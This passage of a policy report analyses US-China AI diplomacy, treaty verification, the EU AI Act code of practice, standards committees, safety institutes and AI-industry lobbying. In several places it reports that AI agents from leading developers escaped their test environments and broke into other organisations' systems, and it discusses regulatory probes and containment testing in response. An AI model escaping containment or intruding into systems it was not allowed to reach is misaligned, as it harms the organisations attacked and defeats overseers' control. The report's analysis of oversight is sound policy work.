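
The American government treats its lead in AI as protection. Bessent said that American developers had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If he is right, a rule that slows American developers weakens this defence even when it makes their own models safer.

Export controls protect that lead by limiting the computing power available to Chinese developers. The best AI chip they can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as second-tier. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department also restricted remote access to advanced chips. Such access had allowed Chinese companies to rent computing power in foreign data centres.

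China wants the controls relaxed, and Roytburg lists this among Xi's main requests in September. But *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that American negotiators kept chips out of the talks on incident alerts. This probably made a small agreement easier, since neither side had to settle the chip dispute first. It also meant the United States wasn't offering what China most wanted in return for a more demanding agreement.

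The United States could in principle relax its chip export controls in exchange for inspections of Chinese training runs. But China could expel the inspectors once it had the chips, which the United States couldn't take back. Selling the chips in small batches for as long as inspections continued would reduce that risk. The offer may also be losing value to China. Asia Times (2026) reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that more controls would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient, and Bessent acknowledged that China was ordering few H200s. He thought China's chip industry was probably many years behind, which, if true, would give the United States time to bargain.

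Beijing also has reason to doubt that a concession on chips would last. Bessent had said publicly that his department and the Commerce Department differed over the restrictions, though he later played this down. William Yang of the International Crisis Group said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that Democrats were signalling they would push for stricter controls when the new Congress took office in January. If China accepted inspectors in return for chips, it might therefore lose the chips within months.

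The chip dispute could also disrupt the AI talks. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. Bessent and He negotiate over trade as well as AI, so a dispute over minerals could easily use up the time and goodwill that an agreement on testing would need.

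### Why Beijing rejects a slowdown

China publicly supports human control of AI and objects to being treated as a threat. According to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other". He proposed that they continue their dialogue and work together to prevent misuse. People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) had complained in June that American companies and politicians were smearing China's AI industry and putting up barriers to cooperation.

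This explains the hostile reception of a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called for slower progress at the frontier and tighter export controls. A commentary in The Brussels Times reported that the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering and that the state newspaper Global Times called it a Cold War playbook. The essay said openly that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible. That condition might make restraint more acceptable to American readers by reducing their fear that China will use the pause to catch up, but the chance to catch up is a large part of what the Chinese government would give up by agreeing.

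The Brussels Times commentary gives reasons to think that China expects to gain on the United States. The gap between their models seems to be shrinking, and China is adding electricity generation much faster. If Chinese developers were three months behind and catching up by a month each year, a two-year freeze would leave them three months behind at the end instead of one. Chinese officials haven't published such a calculation, and the commentary bases its account of their motives on China's economic position. But that account is consistent with what they have said, and it could be right even if they think AI poses risks.

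A safety standard, however, need not keep any country or company in its current position. If both countries required developers to test every new frontier model before release, a Chinese company could still overtake an American one. China's government has shown some interest in this kind of rule. Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, noted in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* that a Chinese safety framework issued on 14 September supports cooperation on evaluation methods. Beijing's rejection of a slowdown is therefore weak evidence that it would reject a testing standard. But supporting cooperation on methods is a much weaker commitment than accepting a shared limit or foreign inspectors.

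China promotes open-weight models abroad, so it would find a standard that restricted them harder to accept. It promotes them partly through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July with 29 countries. Pakistan, one of the organization's founding members, warned at the UN Security Council in September against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, also argued to the Council for openness. He said that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, the safeguards on closed American models stopped his team from using them for defence, so the team used an open Chinese model.

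Chinese officials may be reconsidering complete openness. Reddy reported that they had discussed with companies whether to restrict overseas access to the most advanced models. If China adopted such restrictions for its own reasons, it would give up much less by agreeing to a common rule on releasing dangerous models.

### The argument that a pact helps the rival

McBride and Thierer (2025) oppose binding agreements in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published on the legal website Lawfare. They support dialogue on AI safety, but think the United States would be foolish to accept formal limits on its own industry. They argue that rivals will cheat, that the cheating will be hard to detect, and that it will cause the United States to lose a lead it needs to keep.

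McBride and Thierer argue that governments break legal commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that safety agreements will never bind illiberal states. They point out that China refused to sign even a nonbinding text on responsible military AI. Cheating is a greater worry if the two sides face different pressure at home. An American company that secretly broke a treaty would risk lawsuits, press investigations and whistleblowers. A Chinese company acting with its government's approval would face much less of this, so the same treaty could constrain the American side more.

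China's refusal to sign the military text could support the opposite conclusion, though. A government that planned to ignore its promises would have little reason to turn down a nonbinding one, so China may have refused because it takes such texts seriously and avoids those it doesn't intend to follow. One refusal isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

Detection is difficult partly because nobody has agreed what the rule would be. Arms-control inspectors look for particular weapons, and McBride and Thierer note that nuclear programmes often need parts that are scarce, expensive or hard to move. But people disagree about what a safe or "aligned" AI system is, even within a single country. Checking a system would probably require deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments have strong reasons to withhold. The first national AI safety institutes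 had trouble getting early access even from companies that weren't foreign rivals.

This objection is strongest against a treaty that requires AI to reflect particular values. A rule such as "run this test and report the result" is less vulnerable to it because inspectors would know what to look for. They would still need to confirm that the developer had tested the right model and had not hidden another one.

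McBride and Thierer expect rivals to use any American restraint to catch up or move ahead, with disastrous long-term results for American security. They compare today's competition to the Cold War, when technological superiority was a central part of national defence. If the first country to reach some level of AI could disable its rival's weapons or computer networks, even a brief delay might be fatal, because the rival would have no later chance to punish a breach of the agreement.

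How much a standard endangers the lead depends on what it requires. An American executive order of June 2026 asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. Thirty days is about a third of the 93-day lag that Raschka measured for the best open-weight model. A mandatory wait of that length would reduce the lead considerably if only American companies observed it, but would leave it about the same if both sides did. A developer could also train its next model while it waited. A country that obeyed a ban on training above a certain size would lose much more if the other side broke it.

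A rough calculation shows how the three claims depend on each other. Let B be what a country gains if both sides keep the pact, L what it loses if its rival cheats undetected, q the chance that the rival cheats, and d the chance of detecting this in time to avoid any loss. Signing is worthwhile if (1 − q) × B is greater than q × (1 − d) × L. Suppose B is 10, L is 50 and q is 50%. Signing is then worthwhile only if d is above 80%. If q falls to 20%, d only has to be above 20%. If q stays at 50% but L is only 10, because the lead matters less, any chance of detection is enough. These figures are illustrative, but they show why someone can accept that China might cheat and still favour some agreements.

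The size of B also matters. McBride and Thierer judged it to be small, writing in January 2025 that AI was unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. Since then, according to Reddy, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta have escaped their test environments and gained access to other organisations' systems. These incidents make it more valuable to know how a rival contains its models during testing, although they don't show that AI makes bioweapons easier to build.

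The Chinese government can make the same argument about the United States. It can't see inside American training runs, the American companies are ahead, and a new Congress or president might abandon a treaty. Each side could therefore refuse a treaty that both would benefit from keeping.

### Shared danger and narrow agreements

Supporters of cooperation reply that some AI risks threaten both countries. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy argues that neither country benefits if small groups gain biological capabilities that once required an advanced state laboratory. It also warns that a government could mistake a cyber incident caused by AI for a deliberate attack. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, by the center's deputy director, Xiao (2026), calls for practical cooperation alongside competition.

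The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) identifies four dangers that governments with very different political systems recognise: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators can't control. It also finds growing agreement that somebody should test frontier models for these dangers before release. Governments that recognise the same dangers can still disagree about how likely they are. The testing rules also differ, since the American scheme is voluntary and rejects mandatory licensing.

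Shared danger gives the two governments a stronger reason to cooperate on keeping models away from criminals than on slowing the companies that build them. Neither government gains if terrorists use a model to make a pathogen, so both want to prevent it, although they may argue over who bears the cost. But each might gain an advantage if its own developers took the risk of unsafe training, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

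Reddy considers incident notification the most feasible agreement, followed by common evaluation methods, such as tests of whether a model can escape its test environment. He also discusses identity checks for users of models with dangerous cyber skills, but notes that these conflict with open-weight release. He thinks the two governments are unlikely to limit the development of more capable systems.

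McBride and Thierer's objection mostly doesn't apply to the first item on this list, because an alert doesn't limit what American developers may build. It applies more and more to the later items, as an agreement starts to delay releases or require access to secrets.

### Why incident alerts came first

An alert channel requires little of either government. Each needs officials who can receive a message and respond quickly, but no developer has to delay a training run or give up a product. In the calculation above, the channel's B might be only 2, but if the rival's silence causes a loss of just 1, the channel is worth having when the rival is as likely to stay silent as to report, even if the silence is never detected.

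A country that reports an incident can also benefit from doing so. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Without a warning, Chinese officials might treat this as an attack by the American government and retaliate. A prompt warning from the United States could prevent that. By contrast, a developer that runs an extra safety test bears the whole delay, while people in other countries get part of the benefit.

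Intrusion alerts reveal little about how a company builds its models. The sender chooses what to include, and the victim may already know about the intrusion. A useful test of a model's bioweapon skills reveals much more, because the questions show which steps experts consider difficult and the results show what the model can do. Even sharing only the test's methods could help a rival train a model to pass the test without making it safer.

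The two governments can also open a channel for alerts without agreeing on how to measure danger, because either one can send an alert when it decides that something serious has happened. A training standard would require them to agree on a common test, a failing score and what happens after a failure, and each choice could favour one country's companies.

The same features limit what the channel can do. The passages published in September contain a promise to establish the channel but no duty to use it, so a government that stayed silent about an escaped agent wouldn't clearly violate them. A developer would also have to notice the incident and tell its own government before anyone could warn the other side. The recipient might not believe the warning, since a country that had launched a deliberate attack could also claim it was an accident. To convince the recipient, the sender might have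 to share records of what the agent did, which would reveal more about the agent's abilities and how the company tests it.

The day before Xi's White House visit, Amodei proposed to the Security Council that governments begin with small bans everyone could accept, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. The United States and China instead started with alerts and left verification for later. For the channel to work reliably, they will have to define which incidents to report. That would require them to agree on what counts as a failure to contain a model during testing, which a common training standard would also need to specify.

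## Technical standards bodies and the European code of practice

Technical committees of engineers, often including delegates from rival countries, write the shared definitions and tests that other industries rely on. AI has similar committees, but their documents barely cover frontier training. The European Union has gone further with a code of practice. Outside experts drafted it in less than a year, and most of the leading American developers have accepted at least part of it.

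### How a committee writes a standard

ISO runs its AI committee, JTC 1/SC 42, jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The members are national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China, and each has one vote. They send experts, mostly from companies, consultancies and universities, whose employers usually pay for their time and travel. This favours large companies over charities that can't spare staff for years of meetings.

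A project begins when a member proposes it, the others vote for it and several of them promise to supply experts. A working group then writes a draft and answers comments from the national bodies, often over several rounds. Under ISO's rules, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 40 participating countries vote, 11 can block the draft. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication.

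Many disputes never reach a vote, because the committee aims for consensus, which ISO defines as the absence of sustained opposition on important issues. A delegation can slow a project by filing hundreds of comments, or help to stop it from starting by withholding experts. It can weaken a standard even more easily by getting "shall", which marks a requirement in ISO documents, changed to "should", which marks a recommendation.

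SC 42 also can't choose its own agenda. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, it responds to market demand, as shown by the proposals its members approve. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they can start sooner. ISO and IEC earn money by selling their standards, so a citizen may have to pay to read a document that a law refers to.

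The committee's work on AI has mostly covered terminology, the robustness of neural networks and risk management. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and check its own procedures. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified to this standard. In 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. This is compatible with certification because the standard covers how a company manages AI in general and doesn't specify how to isolate a model during a cyberattack test.

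Europe's version, JTC 21, belongs to CEN and CENELEC, the regional counterparts of ISO and IEC. Its members are also national bodies, but larger countries' votes count for more in the final ballot. American companies can take part through their European offices. A JTC 21 document can have more legal force than an ISO one. If the European Commission has requested a standard and formally recognised the result, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. A company may use another method but must then show that it works.

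In 2023, the Commission asked JTC 21 for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The committee missed its 2025 deadline. The EU has since postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission cited the missing standards as a main reason. The committee's delay may not have been deliberate, since the subject was new and difficult, but a company that wanted to hold up the law would have benefited from it without having to vote against anything.

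None of this work sets rules for frontier training. The AI Act allows the Commission to recognise standards for general-purpose models later, and the code of practice serves in their place until then.

### Who gains from writing the first version

In *Setting International Standards* (2003), the political scientists Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe studied conflict over who bears the costs of technical standards. A company whose existing practice becomes the standard changes little, while the others have to pay to switch. A company's influence depends on hearing about a proposal early enough to alter it and on having an effective way to represent its interests. Mattli and Büthe argued that this favoured European companies, because Europe's standards bodies form a hierarchy that fits the international one. The United States has many competing bodies, so American companies often learned of a proposal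 late or failed to present a common position.

Europe's institutional advantage matters less for frontier AI because Europe has few frontier developers. American companies published the first detailed safety frameworks, which described the dangers they would test for and the precautions they would take. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine later texts, including six American state bills, the EU code's safety chapter and a set of company promises from the Seoul summit. All nine call for developers to have a safety framework, assess and reduce risks, and publish at least a summary of the framework.

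CSIS found that the more modest state bills, which mirror existing industry practice, became law while the most demanding failed. This is what one would expect from Mattli and Büthe's argument if the developers were the first movers. OpenAI and Anthropic have little to change when a legislature requires a framework, whereas a newcomer has to write one. This may also explain why the texts have so much in common. Governments could be converging on good practice, on what companies were willing to accept, or on both.

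### What the European code requires

The AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" (a risk of large-scale harm) once its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it, so notice may be due before training ends. The developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous capabilities the law presumes. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It would have to do this to cover Kimi K2.5 if Epoch AI is right in estimating that the model's training computation was below the threshold.

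In only a few lines, the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The code's safety and security chapter turns these requirements into ten commitments.

A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter must write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The developer must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it must define levels of risk, usually by what a model can do, and decide in advance which levels it will accept and what safeguards each level needs. It must also send the AI Office a report on each model when it brings the model to market.

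The code also sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident. A developer has two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. If a model broke into another company's network, the code's five-day deadline would fall between those in the RAISE Act and SB 53.

The code requires independent evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer looked for qualified evaluators and found none. This is still firmer than the Paris Call's "where appropriate". American legislators have found the subject just as difficult. According to CSIS, New York's legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and California's added it to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it. Illinois has since approved a bill that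 includes it.

The code's main weakness as a common standard is that each developer decides how much risk is acceptable. If two companies were training equally dangerous models, one could stop and the other could continue without either breaking the code. The AI Office can challenge a poor justification, but the code sets no shared limit for it to apply.

About 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups took part in drafting the code, and independent experts chaired the work. The first draft, in November 2024, listed six main risks, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, the compulsory list was down to the present four. The final version came out in July 2025, two months late. For frontier safety, the omission of automated research is more surprising than that of discrimination, because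 a model that speeds up the training of its successors could make all four remaining dangers arrive sooner.

### Who signed, and why Meta refused

Signing the code is voluntary, although the AI Act's duties are mandatory. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of the code. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

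Kaplan had a point about outside evaluation, which the Act doesn't explicitly require. But the Act is so brief that almost any useful guidance would add to it. Meta must still comply with the law and persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

xAI's main objection was to the copyright rules, which are in another chapter. If the code had been a single document, xAI might have rejected all of it. Keeping safety separate from copyright allowed a company that disliked much of European regulation to accept the part most relevant to catastrophic risk. An international standard could use the same approach, as long as the essential duties weren't in the chapter that everyone could skip.

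Four of the five leading American developers have accepted the code's safety chapter, compared with two that signed the Paris Call. A likely reason is that signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it obeys a law it already has to follow, whereas a company that stays out of a declaration loses little. However, no Chinese developer was on the Commission's original list of signatories.

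### The first enforcement cases

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and restrict a model's access to the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

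The AI Office had about 140 staff before enforcement began, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (AP, 2026) reported that another 38 people would join. By 26 August, the Commission had asked more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). If the companies answer fully, the Commission will have more information about training than any summit has obtained.

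In October, the Commission sought details from OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' intrusions. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI must remain under human direction* that the Commission's wider questions to leading developers included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

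Whether the law covers those environments is disputed. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts the incidents outside its scope. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On that reading, the Commission could act after an escape but couldn't order a developer to improve containment beforehand. People familiar with the matter suggested to Bloomberg a somewhat broader argument, that an escape could show the developer had failed to assess risks properly during its internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*).

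Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, it was still assessing their replies. Opening proceedings would be politically risky. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. If the Commission avoids a case for this reason, developers will learn that the code's duties are weaker than they look. A successful case would partly extend a product law to what developers do inside their laboratories.

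### Can one market set the standard?

Europe's rules have spread to other countries before without a treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. In her 2020 book of that name, she explains that it happens only when the market is too valuable to leave, its regulators are competent and strict, and companies find it cheaper to follow one rule everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe.

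Training meets the last condition unusually well. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run won't want to repeat it for European customers, so a European rule on training would affect the model everyone uses. Rules on release are much easier to confine to Europe, since a company can switch off a feature there or launch it later.

But a developer could leave Europe instead of complying. If Europe brought in 20% of a company's profit, the company would accept a training rule that cost it 5% of its worldwide profit, but would do better to leave if the rule cost 30%. A company in a close race might consider even a few months' delay very damaging. A developer could also sell Europeans an older model that met the rules while its staff used a newer one internally. The EU has the least market power over models with no European customers.

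Developers' home governments can also override European rules. When the American government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June, European users lost access to them. China Daily (2026) quoted the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk. A document from the Council of the EU acknowledges that companies mainly develop frontier capabilities outside the EU. Threatening to close a market is much less effective against a government willing to withhold the product.

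A partial common standard could emerge without a treaty, because a developer can write one safety framework that satisfies California, New York and Brussels. However, the laws differ over what counts as a catastrophe. According to CSIS, the American bills set thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the EU also covers harm to fundamental rights and infrastructure. A developer can meet all of these requirements by following the strictest, but American legislators could still object if Europe's wider definition became the effective rule for their companies.

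### The government testing institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023. The institutes develop testing methods, but most have no power to block a model's release. In November 2024, the American government hosted the first meeting of an international network of these institutes, which does not include China. The United States was the network's first chair, and the other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom (MeriTalk's *State, Commerce Launch International Network on AI Safety*).

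The network has run three joint tests, mainly to learn how to test. In the pilot, members tested a model with the software platforms Moonshot and Inspect, and recorded settings such as limits on the length of answers. Singapore AISI says this let them compare methods and discuss how the differences affected the results. Without this work, two governments could test the same model, reach different conclusions and suspect each other of cheating.

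The second test, published in February 2025, examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every member except the United States as a participant. The third, in July 2025, covered AI agents, with parts on cybersecurity, fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The EU's AI Office and two other members ran the cybersecurity part (European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025)).

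In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In October 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

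The new names show a change in political priorities, but they are weak evidence that the work has changed, since AISI still tests for dangerous cyber skills. The American centre's condition is more concerning. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that it had no permanent head, had stopped publishing research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan to move three senior officials there.

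By June, CAISI had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Closer ties to the president could give it more influence over American companies, but foreign governments would have more reason to doubt its results if the White House could alter or withhold them. A standard that relied on governments recognising each other's tests would need institutes that publish their methods and can report unfavourable results about their own country's companies.

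The 2024 paper *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* suggests that different groups should write different standards. The Seoul signatories would set safety thresholds because they have similar views on acceptable risk, while the United States and China would agree on plans for responding to incidents. SC 42 would handle subjects that benefit from wide participation, such as shared methods for studying how models work internally. Assigning incident response to the United States and China now looks sensible, since incidents were the first AI risk for which the two governments promised a channel. But if the Seoul signatories set the thresholds alone, Chinese developers would have no duty to follow them.

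### Could a standard come too early?

Some opponents of a common standard accept its aims but think nobody knows enough to write it. A poor test in an official standard could be worse than none, because developers would train models to pass it and governments would treat a pass as proof of safety. Committees also work more slowly than AI advances. The Council document cites AISI research suggesting that the length of cyber tasks models can complete is doubling within months. If it doubled every six months, it would grow 64-fold during the three years a typical ISO standard takes to write.

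The institutes' discussions lend this objection some support. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which the network agrees, such as stating an evaluation's purpose in advance, making it repeatable and reporting uncertainty. But the network's members hadn't settled how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it, or even how flexible a template for reporting results should be. They finished their first guidance on good practice only in July 2026. It covers subjects such as choosing benchmarks and drawing out a model's full abilities, and the network plans further guidance on agents (AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)).

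Committees can revise a standard, as supporters point out, but a revision needs the same consensus as the original, and companies that have built their procedures around the old version have a reason to resist. Numerical thresholds can also become outdated quickly, as happened to the AI Act's compute threshold with Kimi K2.5. This is less damaging because the Commission can designate smaller models case by case without reopening the law.

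The code asks developers to use methods that are at least state of the art, without naming particular tests. This keeps it from going out of date as quickly as a more precise standard would, but makes it harder to enforce, because developers have considerable freedom to decide what the state of the art is.

Waiting has little advantage for some duties. A deadline for reporting incidents doesn't depend on the science of evaluation, nor does a rule that models must have no internet access during a cyberattack test. NIST, the American standards agency, has listed incident response plans among the subjects ready for standardisation, and methods for explaining a model's decisions among those that need more research. As Mattli and Büthe's work makes clear, delay by governments also lets the developers' own methods become normal practice, which makes them more expensive to replace.

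The objection is strongest for tests of dangerous capabilities, and an expiry date would help. What happens at expiry matters as much as the date. If the whole standard lapsed, its opponents could end it by blocking a replacement, but if the old test stayed in force, the committee could keep using a bad one. A better arrangement would make the duty to test permanent and let only the method expire. Until the committee agreed on a new method, each developer would have to convince a regulator that its own was good enough.

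## How developers have lobbied, pledged and paused

Companies often support AI regulation in general while opposing particular rules, so their statements don't reliably show which common standard they would accept. Lobbying, political donations and decisions to halt training are better evidence, because each requires a company to give something up. Most of this evidence comes from the United States, which requires companies to disclose federal lobbying and election spending. China has no comparable system, so outsiders know little about what Alibaba or DeepSeek asks of the Chinese government.

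### What each kind of company has at stake

| Group | What a common standard could cost it | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Time before release; secrets that evaluators might see | One rule instead of many; rivals face the same delays |
| Open-weight developers, such as Moonshot and Mistral | Freedom to publish weights | Recognised tests that reassure customers |
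| Chip makers, such as Nvidia | Sales, if developers train less or exports shrink | Demand for chips that help inspectors |
| Cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft | The expense of checking who trains what; customers' privacy | Business from developers that need an approved data centre |
| Investors, such as Andreessen Horowitz | Slower growth in the companies they own | Less risk of an accident that leads to much harsher rules |

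The largest companies appear in several rows. Google trains closed models, rents out computing power, designs chips and owns part of Anthropic. Meta publishes the weights of some models and keeps others closed.

If every developer had to stop training for a month, OpenAI and Anthropic would roughly keep their relative positions. Nvidia, which sells to all of them, would lose sales. The leading developers should therefore be more willing than Nvidia to accept a standard that slows everyone, as long as they believe it really will slow everyone.

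### Lobbying in Washington

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each set a company record for federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Their filings show $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The watchdog group POGO put the combined total higher, at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to the companies' accounting methods, which also prevent an exact comparison of their spending.

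Anthropic's lobbying has grown especially fast. The company first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Older companies still have larger lobbying operations. Google, for example, regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

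Federal rules on releasing new models are one of the main subjects of this lobbying. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, links this to the government's June order halting access to Anthropic's Fable model. The administration feared that hostile users would get around the model's safeguards, according to Fortune (2026), and it restored access in stages. A developer that can lose its best product overnight has a reason to want written rules, whatever it thinks about safety or its rivals. Companies also want to influence any rule on whether developers may publish their models' weights.

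OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Such protection matters for a common standard because an agreement among competitors to delay their models could break American competition law, even if made for safety reasons. Developers may need Congress to protect them before they can coordinate on anything that slows them down.

These figures don't show what the lobbying achieved. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a filing doesn't reveal whether a company supports or opposes each part of a bill it lists. Anthropic and Nvidia both reported lobbying on export controls, for example, but Anthropic has publicly called for tighter controls and Nvidia wants to sell more chips abroad.

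### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors spent far more on elections than on lobbying, mostly through super PACs, political committees that may raise unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. An opposing group, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic's $40 million is about seven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

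The two networks disagreed mainly about who should regulate AI. Leading the Future wanted a single national framework and opposed what it called a patchwork of state laws. Public First backed candidates who favoured stricter oversight. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025) reported in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Meta had set up two super PACs of its own to support candidates friendly to AI.

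Leading the Future and Public First had their most expensive direct contest in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June. His defeat could discourage other legislators from sponsoring such bills, even though many factors affect a primary's outcome and the side that spent less won this one.

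| Network | Spending, by its own or reported count | Congressional candidates elected |
|---|---|---|
| Public First (stricter rules) | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future (lighter federal rules) | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The success rates aren't comparable, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Two of its races were also still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI safety bills, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

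The two networks' spending contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action and told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. His case would be stronger if the count included the donors' other political spending. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). But their interests go well beyond AI, so not all of that money counts as opposition to safety rules.

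The industry groups also seem to have learned that open support from AI companies can hurt a candidate. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Brockman withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

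Senate races matter most for a treaty because the US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve one. Since 34 senators can block a treaty, an industry group that opposed an AI treaty would need far fewer allies than a group that supported it.

### What happened to the state bills

State legislatures publish successive drafts of their bills, which makes it easier to see what changed after companies objected. California's first major attempt to regulate frontier AI was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government.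 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it.

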